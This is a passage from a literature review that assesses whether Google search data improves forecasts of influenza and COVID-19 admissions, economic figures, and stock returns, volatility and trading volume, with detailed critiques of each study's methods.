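| Grouped, smoothed and without trends | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

All figures are relative to the ARIMA model. Raw Google data generally made forecasts worse, improving them in only four places, while the fully cleaned data improved them in 88% of states. Djorno and colleagues report a 58% national gain, measured in squared error. RMSE fell by 35% nationally and 13% across the states.

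Grouping made by far the largest difference, but more changed with it than the table shows. For the raw data, Djorno and colleagues used the 2% of terms most correlated with admissions before the test, about ten per place. For the cleaned data they used the top quarter of a much shorter list, about six per place. Ten useless predictors would raise the expected squared error of a regression on 104 weeks by about 11%, so estimation error alone cannot explain how much the raw data worsened the forecasts. A change in the relationship between searches and flu is a more likely cause. Google changed its data collection in January 2022, in the middle of the first fitting window, and during the two years of that window people also searched for fever and cough because of COVID-19.

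The comparison does not show whether a different model could have made use of the raw data. Unlike ARGO, the ARIMA model has no penalty that can drop search terms that predict poorly. Djorno and colleagues deliberately chose a simple model to keep the effect of cleaning visible. Running ARGO on the raw Google Trends data for the same 80 weeks would have shown whether cleaning and penalties are substitutes.

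The significance tests gave mixed results. Across all states, a paired t-test found a highly significant improvement (p = 0.000003), but it treated 80 weeks in each of 51 places as 4,080 separate observations. Flu rises and falls in most states at about the same time, so the real amount of evidence is much smaller. For the country as a whole, the same kind of test found no significant difference in average error (p = 0.37), while the Diebold-Mariano test found one (p = 0.044). The Diebold-Mariano test was one-sided, meaning it looked only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Such a weak result despite a 58% cut in squared error suggests that a few weeks near the peaks produced much of the gain.

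Two other details may have made the cleaned data look better than they were. Djorno and colleagues collected terms from Google's list of top flu queries for the whole period since 2004, which includes the two test seasons. Hospitals also did not have to report flu admissions until February 2022, so the researchers estimated most of the earlier admissions from other flu data. The fitting windows for the first season therefore contain many estimates.

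### Product sales and economic figures

Economic series are shorter than flu records, and most are monthly. Varian and Choi published a revised paper in December 2011 that tested whether search data improved predictions of sales by US car and parts dealers. Their baseline model predicted sales from those of the previous month and the same month a year earlier. They then added Google's search indices for two categories of query, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance". In a rolling test from June 2005, adding the indices cut the mean absolute error from 6.34% to 5.66%, a reduction of 11%. The reduction was 21% during the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, which implies only about 5% in the other months. Varian and Choi had picked the two categories because they improved the fit over the whole record, so the choice already drew on data from the test months.

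A 2009 draft of the 2011 paper used Ford's monthly sales as an example. In *Can Google Trends data improve near-term forecasting?*, Sglavo tried to reproduce that example with software from his employer, the analytics company SAS. Exponential smoothing of past sales, with no search data, fitted better than the search model. Like the draft's comparison, this one was in-sample, so it does not show which method forecasts better. The 2011 paper did not add exponential smoothing to its car-sales test.

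New products have no past sales, but other public data can serve as a baseline. In *What Can Search Predict?*, Goel (2009) describes how his team compared search data with such baselines for films, video games and songs. The baselines often predicted better than searches did, and adding search data to them generally improved predictions modestly. Goel thought searches were most useful where a good baseline is hard to build, because search data are cheap and cover almost any subject.

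How much search data improves unemployment forecasts depends on the test period. In 2009 Varian and Choi reported that adding search data cut the error in forecasting new benefit claims by nearly 16%. In the revised paper, with data to July 2011, it raised the error from 3.37% to 3.68%. Search data still helped during the recession, when the error fell from 3.98% to 3.44%, and around four turning points, where the gains ranged from under 1% to 22%. But Varian and Choi identified these turning points afterwards, and a forecaster who wanted to use search data only near turning points would have to recognise one as it happened.

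Francesco D'Amuri and Juri Marcucci had reported more favourable results, finding that searches for a single term, *jobs*, helped forecast the US unemployment rate. Tuhkuri (2016), in *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, objected that people search for jobs for many reasons, and that the earlier studies all relied on one event, the rise and slow fall of unemployment after 2008. He combined the 13 most popular searches about unemployment benefits into one index and also checked the results with data for individual states. The index improved forecasts, but the gains were modest, limited to the near future and concentrated in certain periods.

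Tuhkuri's index also responded to politics, jumping around July 2010, when the president signed an extension of unemployment benefits, and again in January 2014, when the extension ended. Either jump could have happened without a change in the number of people out of work. His baseline model used the unemployment rates from one and twelve months earlier. Standard model-selection criteria favoured using 13 past months, but he judged 130 months of data too few to estimate that many coefficients. A longer record would have let the baseline include more past months, so part of the modest gain from search data may come from information in those months.

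## Forecast tests using only data available on the day: influenza and COVID-19

Most of the tests described so far gave the models official figures in their final, revised form. Several research groups have instead tested models on past seasons using the figures as they stood on each date. Forecasting contests are even stricter, because they collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### How much early figures change

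Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, found that the CDC had revised its first-published figures for influenza-like illness by up to 25% in either direction. After ten weeks, most figures were within 5% of their final value. Even small revisions can change which week appears to be the peak. In the data available in May 2015, flu in the region that includes New York peaked at 5.22% in the week of 25 January, but in the data available in March 2018, it peaked at 5.25% in the week of 21 December.

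First counts of hospital patients are usually too low, because staff need time to match test results with admission records. Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019), in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, give the example of adults aged 18 to 49 in one week of the 2013–14 season. The first published rate was 1.1 per 100,000 people, which was revised to 1.9 a week later, 2.2 the week after, and finally 2.4. A naive forecast made from the first figure would have started at less than half the final rate.

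These revisions can make searches look more or less useful than they are. Combining a forecast from past flu with an equally accurate, independent estimate from searches cuts the RMSE by 29%, as in the ARGO example. Suppose each has an error variance of 1 when the flu figures are final, and having only early figures adds 0.5 to the variance of the forecast from past flu. The best weighted average then has a variance of 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the forecast from past flu alone, so the RMSE falls by 37%. A test on final data would understate this improvement.

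The opposite error arises when the added data can be revised later. Insurance claims, for instance, keep coming in for weeks, so a test that uses the complete claims gives the model information it would not have had on the day. Search data are less affected, although a new download from Google Trends can differ from an old one.

### Adding searches to a strong flu model

Osthus and colleagues wanted to explain why published studies kept finding that internet data improved flu forecasts when the CDC's forecasting contests did not show the same benefit. In the contest's second year, four of the seven models used internet data, but the two best did not. The published studies may have found a benefit because they added internet data to simple models that had a lot of room for improvement.

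Osthus and colleagues started from their own Dynamic Bayesian Model, which combines equations for the spread of infection with a statistical component. It used only the CDC's figures for influenza-like illness, yet it scored better on national forecasts than every entry in the 2015–16 and 2016–17 contests.

They fitted it on the figures available at each date, which they took from an archive kept by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. To allow for later revisions, they mixed each published figure with the model's own estimate for that week:

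adjusted figure = w × model's estimate + (1 − w) × published figure, with w = (0.75 ÷ n)²

Here n is the number of weeks since the CDC first published the figure. The model's estimate gets 56% of the weight when n is 1, 14% when n is 2 and 6% when n is 3. Osthus and colleagues chose the 0.75 by judgement.

They then used searches to make a nowcast that filled the one-week gap before the next official figure. For search terms, they converted the titles of the 573 Wikipedia articles linked from the article "Influenza" into Google queries. This avoided the Google Flu Trends method of picking terms because they happened to match past flu levels. A LASSO regression, fitted on the two previous seasons and the current season so far, kept an average of 17 queries. The correlation between nowcasts and final figures averaged 0.885 but ranged from 0.575 to 0.988 across places and seasons.

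The experiment compared three versions of the model. One had no nowcast, and another treated the search nowcast as an official figure. The third used the final official figure for the missing week, which was not available on the day, to show the most that any nowcast could contribute. Each version made forecasts for the country and ten regions in 25 weeks of each of the five seasons from 2012–13 to 2016–17. The targets were ILI one to four weeks after the latest official figure, the start of the season, and the timing and height of the peak.

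The score, called forecast skill, is the probability that a forecast gave to outcomes close to the true one, averaged in a way that lowers the score for confident mistakes. For ILI, "close" means within half a percentage point of the true value.

| Version | Average skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No nowcast | 0.368 | – |
| Nowcast from searches | 0.402 | 9% |
| Perfect nowcast | 0.442 | 20% |

Adding search data improved an already good model and achieved a little under half of the possible gain. The improvement of 0.034 was about equal to the gap between first and seventh place among the 30 models in the 2016–17 contest. Average skill rose in every region and every season, though only slightly in 2012–13 and 2015–16.

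The gain was largest for the week the nowcast covered and shrank with each week after that. Forecasts of the season's start and peak hardly improved, even with the perfect nowcast. Knowing this week's flu level exactly doesn't help much in predicting how high the peak will be.

A more serious weakness is that in December and early January, when flu usually climbs fastest, the version with searches made worse short-term forecasts than the version without them. Osthus and colleagues concluded that the nowcasts were biased in those weeks. The design may have made the bias worse, because the nowcast regression did not include past flu figures, and the main model treated nowcasts as official data, so it could not give doubtful ones less weight. ARGO avoids both problems by putting searches and past flu into one regression.

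### Hospital admissions for flu

Kandula and colleagues measured the gain from correcting for revisions separately from the gain from adding a nowcast. They forecast weekly flu hospitalization rates for five age groups and for all ages together, using data from a CDC network of about 250 hospitals in 13 states. Their main model runs 300 simulations of how flu spreads and adjusts them all each week to fit the latest rates.

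The researchers first ran the forecasting model on the rates the CDC had published at the time. They then replaced the two latest rates with estimates of their final values from a separate model trained on past revisions. Finally, they added a nowcast for the week with no published rate, made from 280 search terms and an autoregressive forecast.

The table gives average log scores for the 2014–15 to 2016–17 seasons. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to outcomes within 10% of the true rate, or within one week of the true peak. Scores closer to zero are better.

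| Target | Rates as published | Revisions corrected | Corrected, with nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −2.73 | −2.33 | −2.13 |
| Two weeks ahead | −2.89 | −2.57 | −1.64 |
| Three weeks ahead | −2.99 | −2.74 | −2.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −3.10 | −2.90 | −2.87 |
| Height of peak | −2.35 | −1.87 | −1.87 |
| Week of peak | −1.65 | −1.74 | −1.73 |
| **Average** | −2.62 | −2.36 | −2.17 |

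Correcting for revisions raised the average log score by 0.26, and adding the nowcast raised it by a further 0.19. A typical forecast gave the true outcome a probability of about 7% with published rates, 9% after the correction and 11% with the nowcast as well. The baseline, an average of other seasons, scored −2.74, so the uncorrected model was only slightly better than assuming an ordinary year.

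Most of the improvement from the nowcast is in the two-week forecasts, and the average gain over the other five targets is only 0.04. The gain looks larger when measured by the average percentage error of the single-number forecasts, which the nowcast cut by 9% one week ahead and by about 20% two to four weeks ahead.

Searches also cannot be credited with all of the nowcast's gain, because the autoregressive forecast inside it would have filled some of the gap alone. The test used the hospital rates available on the day, but Kandula and colleagues trained the model that corrects revisions on all the other seasons, including later ones. They also chose search terms by their match with hospital rates from 2009–10 onwards, which gave the list a further advantage if those rates ran into the test seasons.

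### COVID-19 cases in 2020

The most careful test of this kind is by McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*. They forecast daily new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, averaged over seven days, in 306 US hospital regions. They made forecasts on every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, looking 7 to 21 days ahead.

Their AR model predicts future cases from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The extended models add the same three values of one other indicator:

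Yₜ₊ₐ = α + β₀Yₜ + β₁Yₜ₋₇ + β₂Yₜ₋₁₄ + γ₀Xₜ + γ₁Xₜ₋₇ + γ₂Xₜ₋₁₄

Y is the case rate, X is the indicator, a is the number of days ahead, and the Greek letters are coefficients. McDonald and colleagues fitted the equation separately for seven points of the probability distribution, from 2.5% to 97.5%, so each forecast gives ranges instead of a single number. They refitted it every day on the latest 21 days of data from all 306 regions, 6,426 observations in all. With so much data and so few coefficients, estimation error, a problem in smaller studies, hardly matters.

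They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which has become the standard measure in epidemic forecasting. Each range contributes

a × (upper end − lower end) + 2 × (distance from the range to the actual value)

where a is the probability the forecaster assigns to values outside the range. Take an 80% range from 20 to 30 cases, so that a is 0.2. If the actual value is 25, the range scores 2. If it is 33, the range scores 2 + 6 = 8. A lower total is better, so a forecaster gains from narrow ranges only if they contain the outcome. The WIS adds up the scores for several ranges and for the central forecast.

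All the models beat a baseline that repeated the latest case rate, but by at most 20%, and by only about 10% at 21 days. The AR model accounted for most of this improvement. The table shows what each indicator added to the AR model. The p-values come from a Diebold-Mariano test over all horizons.

| Indicator | Gain over the AR model | Better than AR while cases rose? | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
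| Insurance claims for confirmed COVID-19 | Among the largest at short horizons | No | 0.132 |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms | Among the largest at short horizons | No | 0.092 |
| Facebook survey asking whether people know someone ill nearby | Moderate, and the largest at long horizons | No | 0.006 |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | Moderate | Yes | 0.103 |
| Insurance claims for COVID-like symptoms | Almost none | No | 0.177 |

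McDonald and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the indicators by replacing the indicators with values drawn at random from the same records, and the gains disappeared.

The AR model forecasts too few cases during a rise and too many during a fall. Most indicators corrected only the second error, so they helped mainly when cases were flat or falling. The search indicator was the only one that beat the AR model on average while cases were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning. For flu, by contrast, searches made forecasts worse during the steepest part of the season. Loss of smell is a more specific symptom than the fever and cough behind many flu searches, which may explain part of the difference.

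The search data were less realistic than the rest of the test. Google began publishing the series only in early September 2020, and for the rest of the year it arrived at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues used the final values with no delay, on the grounds that Google could in principle have published them sooner. The test therefore shows what searches could have added if Google had published the data promptly.

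Two other choices probably made the search indicator less useful for forecasting. Google withheld values in places with few searches, so on average only 105 of the 306 regions had data, and McDonald and colleagues entered zeros for the others. Google also scaled the series separately in each region, but the model used a single set of coefficients for the whole country.

The statistical evidence for searches is moderate. The improvement had a p-value of 0.103 with an arithmetic mean and 0.026 with a geometric mean, which gives less influence to a few very large errors. The gains from the indicators were small in most regions, typically 2.5% to 10%.

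### What revised data would have shown

McDonald and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with revised figures and reported the results in *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*. For forecasts seven days ahead, every model had a WIS at least 8% larger with the data available on the day than with revised data. The difference shrank at longer horizons, where the latest figures matter less.

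The revisions also changed which indicators looked useful. Claims for COVID-like symptoms easily beat the AR model and matched the best indicators on revised data, but added almost nothing with the data available on the day. This was because the claims for recent days were so incomplete.

Both versions of the experiment used the same search series, so the search model's loss of accuracy came entirely from revisions to the case counts. The AR model also lost accuracy because of those revisions. Revised data therefore made the search model look more accurate than it was, but much of this effect cancels out in a comparison with the AR model.

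The supplement also reports forecasts for whole states, where the AR model was harder to beat because case counts in large populations are less noisy. Only the search indicator clearly beat it at every horizon. The AR model also performed about as well as the best entries to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts that the CDC used, and it beat the hub's combined forecast at short horizons. However, McDonald and colleagues made these comparisons afterwards, whereas the hub's teams had to submit their forecasts on the day.

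### Live forecasting contests

The CDC has run its flu forecasting contest, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season, apart from a break during the pandemic. Teams submit forecasts every week, and since 2021–22 they have forecast flu hospital admissions. The contest's baseline repeats the latest weekly figure with ranges around it, and its ensemble takes the median of the teams' forecasts.

The ensemble is much harder to beat than the baseline. According to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble was more accurate than 27 of the 28 models assessed, while the baseline was more accurate than nine. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored both over three seasons. The table gives the ensemble's WIS relative to the baseline's.

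| Season | United States | States and territories |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The ensemble's advantage was greatest in 2024–25, a season of rapid changes, with two peaks and more than 50,000 admissions in the worst week.

These results do not show whether teams that used search data did better than the others, because the CDC's evaluation sorts models by method, such as statistical or machine learning, and a model of any type can include search data. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) also compares types of model, over ten seasons up to 2024–25. No type was consistently best, and the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

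Before the 2024–25 season, Delphi tested several additions to its AR models on data from the previous year, including emergency department visits, virus levels in wastewater and Google's data on symptom searches. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, report that emergency visits improved the forecasts most of the three, even though Delphi gave the model the latest search values with no delay and made the emergency data arrive about a week late. Delphi also noted that the search series had a history of suddenly disappearing, which left long gaps between updates.

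Delphi's final models for that season used emergency visits and no search data. For flu, its entry had an average WIS of 139.7, close to the ensemble's 140.8, while the best single model scored 128.6. For COVID-19, the ensemble came first with 35.2, and Delphi's entry scored 44.8, largely because its early forecasts were poor. When Delphi scored its component models afterwards, the one that used emergency visits throughout beat the COVID-19 ensemble.

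Delphi also measured how much data revisions affected its forecasts by giving the same model the latest, corrected data. Its flu forecasts improved by about 20%, but its COVID-19 forecasts did not improve significantly. For flu admissions, better estimates of how the first counts will change may therefore help more than another data source. However, Delphi's own attempt to correct the counts made its flu forecasts worse.

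For the 2025–26 season, Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) tracked the flu forecasts week by week, and a matching page covered COVID-19. Both pages list models only by team and name, so they can't show whether search data improved the forecasts. A fair test would need teams to submit two forecasts each week that differ only in whether they use search data.

### What health agencies use

The CDC's own tools now rely mainly on health system data. According to agency text reproduced in *US FluView*, the CDC uses emergency department visits to estimate whether respiratory infections are growing or declining in each state. Data on these visits arrive quickly and cover most of the country, which are some of the advantages researchers once sought in search data. News coverage distorts them less than it distorts searches, because they come from people who were ill enough to seek care.

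Search data can still reach the CDC through the contests. Kandula and colleagues at Columbia University submitted weekly forecasts from their search-assisted model to FluSight for two seasons. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) still listed Columbia among the teams, though the list does not show whether Columbia's current model uses searches. Even if it does, the ensemble would dilute the effect of searches, because it takes the median of many forecasts, most of which could be made without search data.

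## Retrospective forecast tests: share returns, volatility and trading volume

Share prices and trading volumes are final almost as soon as an exchange publishes them, so tests on old market data avoid most of the revision problems that affect disease counts. Search data also has no advantage in timeliness, because forecasters always have the latest price. Past returns predict future returns much less well than past volatility and volume predict their own future values, so each target needs its own baseline, and search data has performed differently against each.

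### Returns

The standard baseline for forecasts of returns is the historical mean, the average return to date. In *Market Returns and a Tale of Two Types of Attention*, Da, Hua and colleagues (2023) tested search-based forecasts against a version of this baseline, using US data from 2004 to 2019. For each share, they compared the day's searches for its ticker symbol with the median of the previous six months. They left out tickers with an everyday meaning, such as GPS, the symbol of the clothing company Gap. They averaged the results, giving large companies more weight, to get a daily measure of private investors' attention to the whole market.

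A rise of one standard deviation in this measure preceded a fall of about 0.23% in the market over the following week, as the attention theory predicts. To test the model out of sample, the researchers fitted it on the previous 500 trading days and forecast the market's return over five days, starting two days after the searches. An earlier start would have made the search day overlap with the return period, because Google's day ends some hours after the US market closes. From August 2006 to December 2019 the out-of-sample R-squared was 1.49%, and the gain was significant in both the Diebold-Mariano and Clark-West tests.

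The choice of baseline may have inflated the search model's R-squared. Da, Hua and colleagues used the average return over the same 500 days, about 100 weeks, as the baseline. Estimating a mean from 100 weeks of returns raises the expected squared error by about 1%. If the true mean return is roughly constant, an average over several decades would avoid most of that error, and the R-squared would fall to about 0.5%.

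The result also depends on the search terms. Searches for the names of market indices, used instead of individual tickers, gave weak and inconsistent results. A measure of professional investors' attention, based on what Bloomberg terminal users read, did not beat the baseline over the whole test, but it did ahead of major scheduled news, with an R-squared of 1.1% to 1.2%.

*Investor Attention and Stock Returns* (2021) combined several measures of attention into one index, which predicted US market returns out of sample. But each measure had little predictive power by itself.

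Verloren van Themaat (2012), in *Daily Online Search Volume As A Timely Measure For Investor Attention*, forecast the next day's abnormal return (the part not explained by general market movements) for individual companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2010. A model based on searches was significantly more accurate than an autoregressive (AR) model with one past return, but adding searches to the AR model did not improve it. One explanation is that the previous day's return mostly adds noise, and the search model was more accurate because it left that return out. If so, the historical mean might have been at least as accurate as both models.

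### What an R-squared of 1% is worth

An R-squared of 1% would be negligible for flu, but John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed in 2008 why it can matter for shares. Their argument concerns an investor who divides money between shares and safe government bills, and who buys more shares when the expected return is higher. The investor's expected return above the safe rate is

without a forecast: S² ÷ γ

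with a forecast: (S² + R²) ÷ (γ × (1 − R²))

S is the Sharpe ratio, the market's average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. A reasonable Sharpe ratio for the US market is 0.4 a year, which makes S² about 0.013 a month. With γ at 3, a monthly R² of 1% raises the expected return from 5.3% a year to 9.4%. The gain is large because R² is nearly as big as S². After allowing for the extra risk the investor takes, the forecasts are worth about 2% of the portfolio a year.

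The formula ignores trading costs and assumes that the investor knows the model's coefficients exactly. Applied to a weekly R-squared of 1.49%, it implies that the forecasts are worth about 13% a year. Da, Hua and colleagues, who allowed for a trading cost of 0.5%, put the value at 2.26%. Timing may also explain the gap, because their forecasts were most accurate when markets were volatile, with an R-squared of 2.70%, and a cautious investor holds few shares then.

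A small R-squared is also easy to get by chance. Suppose a researcher fits a model on ten years of monthly returns and forecasts the next ten. A useless search term makes the forecasts worse on average, but it still has roughly an 8% chance of an out-of-sample R-squared above 1%. With 20 unrelated useless terms, the chance that at least one exceeds 1% is about 80%. Google Trends data begin in 2004, so few years are left for testing a promising term on fresh data.

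### The volatility baseline

Researchers usually measure volatility as realized volatility, the square root of the sum of squared returns over short intervals. If the price moves by 0.5%, −1% and 0.2% in three intervals, realized volatility is √(0.25 + 1 + 0.04), or about 1.1%.

The usual baseline is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It predicts tomorrow's volatility from the latest day, week and month:

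log Vₜ₊₁ = c + b₁ log Vₜ + b₂Wₜ + b₃Mₜ + eₜ₊₁

Vₜ is realized volatility on day t, Wₜ is the average of log V over the latest five trading days, and Mₜ is its average over the latest 22, about a month. c and b are coefficients, and e is the error. When log V jumps for one day, the daily term rises by the full jump, the weekly term by a fifth of it and the monthly term by a twenty-second. The forecast rises at once and then falls back slowly, as real volatility tends to do. To test whether searches improve the forecast, a researcher adds g·log Sₜ, where S is the search index. Because the model uses logarithms, rescaling the whole index changes only the constant c.

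### Gains over past volatility

Dimpfl and Jank (2011), in *Can internet search queries help to predict stock market volatility?*, ran this test on the Dow Jones Industrial Average in the United States, the FTSE 100 in Britain, the CAC 40 in France and the DAX in Germany. For each index, they used daily searches for its name ("Dow", "FTSE", "CAC" or "DAX") in its home country. They fitted the models on data from July 2006 to June 2008, then forecast each day up to June 2011, refitting daily on all the data so far. The table shows how much adding searches to the HAR model reduced squared error.

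| Index | One day ahead | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 1.4% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| FTSE 100 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| CAC 40 | 5.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| DAX | 4.8% | 4.2% | 8.2% |

Adding searches improved the forecasts in all 12 cases, though the percentage cuts in RMSE are only about half as large as those in squared error. The gains would have looked far bigger against a weaker baseline. For the CAC 40 two weeks ahead, adding searches to an AR model with one past value cut the squared error by 52%, but the HAR model without searches was still more accurate than the AR model with them.

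Most of the benefit came from turbulent periods, above all the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. On 10 October 2008, searches for "Dow" rose to more than 11 times their average. The HAR model often underestimated volatility during the crisis and adjusted more slowly, but the two models gave almost the same forecasts in the calm months before it. The four markets fell together, so the 12 results are far from independent. In 2011, Google published daily search figures about a day late, which would have delayed the one-day forecasts in practice. The later journal article by Dimpfl and Jank (2016) again reported gains for the Dow, which had the smallest one-day gain in the table.

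Weekly data on the Dow gave a less favourable result for the same kind of model. Hamid and Heiden (2015), in *Forecasting volatility with empirical similarity and Google Trends*, used searches in a different way, letting them control how quickly volatility fades:

next week's volatility = kₜ × this week's volatility

The multiplier kₜ changes every week according to how similar the search data and volatility have recently been. Volatility dies away when kₜ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The model forecast significantly better than the HAR model, especially in turbulent markets. Hamid (2015), in *Advances in the prediction of stock market volatility*, adds that including searches as an extra term in a linear regression did not improve the forecasts. The data ran from January 2004 to October 2013.

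Hamid and Heiden also tested the model on Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as one week in a hundred. Banks use it to decide how much capital to hold. The model's estimates were more accurate and required less capital because they overestimated risk less often.

The search data may not account for all of these gains. Hamid describes an earlier study in which a similarity model built only from past volatility also beat the HAR model for the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and Japan's Nikkei index. Isolating the effect of searches would require running the Dow model twice, once with searches controlling the multiplier and once with another market variable in their place.

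### Option-implied volatility

The baselines in these studies were built from past prices, but traders also publish a forecast of volatility, in effect, through the prices of options. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price up to a set date. A right to buy at today's price pays off if the asset rises and costs nothing further if it falls, so it is worth more when people expect larger swings. For such an option, the approximate relation is

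option price ≈ 0.4 × asset price × volatility × √(years to expiry)

Implied volatility is the volatility at which this kind of formula gives the option's market price. If a share costs $100 and a one-month option on it costs $2.30, the implied volatility is 2.30 ÷ (0.4 × 100 × √(1/12)), or about 20% a year. If the option's price rises to $3.46, the implied volatility is 30%. The VIX, the best-known published measure, gives the implied volatility of the S&P 500 over the next 30 days.

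Implied volatility is a fair benchmark for search data because any forecaster could have looked it up on the day, and nobody revises it later. It can also reflect events that past prices cannot, such as a central bank meeting next week. Option traders can see Google Trends too, and they lose money if they ignore useful information, so option prices may already include the information in search data. Because option sellers also charge for bearing risk, implied volatility can exceed the volatility they expect, but a regression can correct for this if the excess is steady.

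Basistha, Kurov and Wolfe (2019), in *Volatility Forecasting*, tested whether searches improve volatility forecasts once a model includes implied volatility. They used weekly data from 2004 or 2005 to August 2015 for two share indices, two currencies and two commodities. Their basic model predicted volatility from its values in the previous two weeks. They took searches for terms such as "dow", "euro" and "oil" from the relevant finance categories of Google Trends to exclude queries such as "canadian hockey league". The table gives out-of-sample squared errors relative to those of the model without the added predictor, averaged over many lengths of fitting period.

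| Market | Searches added to past volatility | Implied volatility added to past volatility | Searches added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Dow Jones | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Euro | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| Canadian dollar | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gold | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Crude oil | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Implied volatility cut the squared error of volatility forecasts by 15% to 37%, while searches cut it by at most 9%. Once implied volatility was in the model, searches changed the error by 1% or less in every market except crude oil, where they cut it by 7%. Searches had looked useful before implied volatility was added, with a correlation with realized volatility of 0.75 for the Dow and 0.65 for the euro. In in-sample Granger tests that left out implied volatility, they also predicted volatility in five of the six markets.

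Basistha and colleagues also split the unexpected weekly movements in searches and in implied volatility into a shared part and a part specific to each. The shared part explained 9% to 23% of the variation in later volatility, the part specific to implied volatility explained 5% to 20%, and the part specific to searches explained about 2% at most. Searches therefore seem to be a noisier measure of something that option prices already reflect.

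In-sample evidence is slightly more favourable to searches. Basistha and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Michal Dzielinski in which searches still helped to explain S&P 500 volatility after controlling for implied volatility. Their own out-of-sample tests for predictive content, which serve the same purpose as the Clark-West test, remained significant for the Canadian dollar, gold and crude oil. But the gain for the Canadian dollar and gold was 1%, too small to matter to most forecasters.

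The objection is not conclusive against Hamid and Heiden's model, because Basistha and colleagues added searches only as linear terms. It also does not apply where there are no actively traded options, as with many small companies. But Basistha and colleagues used a fairly simple baseline, and they point out that searches would add even less to a better one. Their conclusions did not change when they split the data into periods before, during and after the financial crisis.

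### Searches compared with news and social media

Halousková and Lyócsa (2025), in *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy*, compared search data with other measures of attention, including newer ones built from text. Their sample covered 404 large US companies from March 2010 to February 2021. They measured interest in ten kinds of scheduled economic news, such as inflation figures and central bank decisions, using Google searches, Twitter posts, newspaper articles and Wikipedia page views. They also counted the analysts who had published estimates before each announcement. A language model rated how positive or negative the Twitter and newspaper text was.

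Adding these measures improved the volatility forecasts for almost all 404 companies. Google searches, newspapers, Twitter and the analyst counts all helped, while Wikipedia views added little. The improvements appeared only in machine-learning models, which can pick up relationships that a straight-line regression misses. The most important topic was the central bank's interest-rate meetings, followed by the labour market.

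The largest average improvement, 14.99%, came on days of extreme price swings, from models that used the tone of the text. A search index cannot measure tone, because it records only how often people look something up. Nobody knows in advance which days will be extreme, so the average gain over all days is a better guide to practical value. The test also had some look-ahead bias, because its general stock-market terms included "Robinhood", a trading app that did not exist when the sample began.

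Searches alone improve forecasts less consistently for individual companies. *A Study of Internet Search Volume's Contribution to Day-Ahead Volatility Forecasts* added search volume to HAR models and found that it improved one-day forecasts for only some of the companies tested. The improvement was larger when the model separated a company's own volatility from that of the whole market, and when Google's company and investing filters removed irrelevant searches. Both steps make sense if searches for a company reflect news about that company. But when many companies are tested, forecasts for some would improve by chance.

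*Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment* (2025) compared searches with online discussion of AMC, a US cinema chain whose shares became popular with private investors in 2021. Google searches had a correlation of about 0.48 with the share price, against 0.08 or less for one standard measure of the tone of Reddit posts. This makes searches the better gauge of public interest in AMC, but it does not show that they predict the price, since a price spike also leads people to search.

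Option prices may already reflect the information in text-based measures, just as they may for searches. Gentini and Nakane (2026), in *NEWS IV*, address this by combining news topics with the HAR components and implied volatility in one model for a fund that tracks Brazilian shares. Comparing such a model with and without Google searches would test this directly for search data.

### Trading volume

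Trading volume has the most consistent correlations with searches but the weakest forecast tests. The natural baseline is an autoregressive model of the logarithm of volume. Volume also varies with the day of the week and jumps around company results, so a daily baseline should account for both.

Basistha and colleagues provide a partial test of whether searches improve on predictions from past volume. Their weekly models included past volume, returns and volatility. Searches from the previous two weeks helped to predict trading volume in-sample in four of the six markets: the S&P 500, the euro, gold and crude oil. The test statistics imply that searches cut the in-sample squared error by about 1.5% for the S&P 500 and 4% for gold.

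With implied volatility added to the model, searches still predicted trading volume for the S&P 500, gold and crude oil. They no longer predicted it for the euro, but now did for the Dow. A result that depends on whether one variable is included is not very reliable, though the gold and crude oil results held in both versions. For the S&P 500, the Dow and the Canadian dollar, trading volume also predicted searches.

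*What makes stocks sensitive to investor sentiment* (2025) used a much wider set of terms. It built a weekly index of investor mood for 2018 to 2022 from the most popular of more than 92,000 words in business, finance and general dictionaries, and found that the index was associated with the trading volume of 500 randomly chosen US companies. This supports using searches to measure mood, but a forecaster would also need to know whether they improve on forecasts based on last week's volume.

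Preis and colleagues and Bordino and colleagues, whose studies established the link between searches and trading volume, did not make that out-of-sample comparison either. Their strongest correlations are within the same week or day, which is of little use for forecasting because exchanges report volume immediately.

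## Retrospective forecast tests: oil, metals and cryptocurrencies

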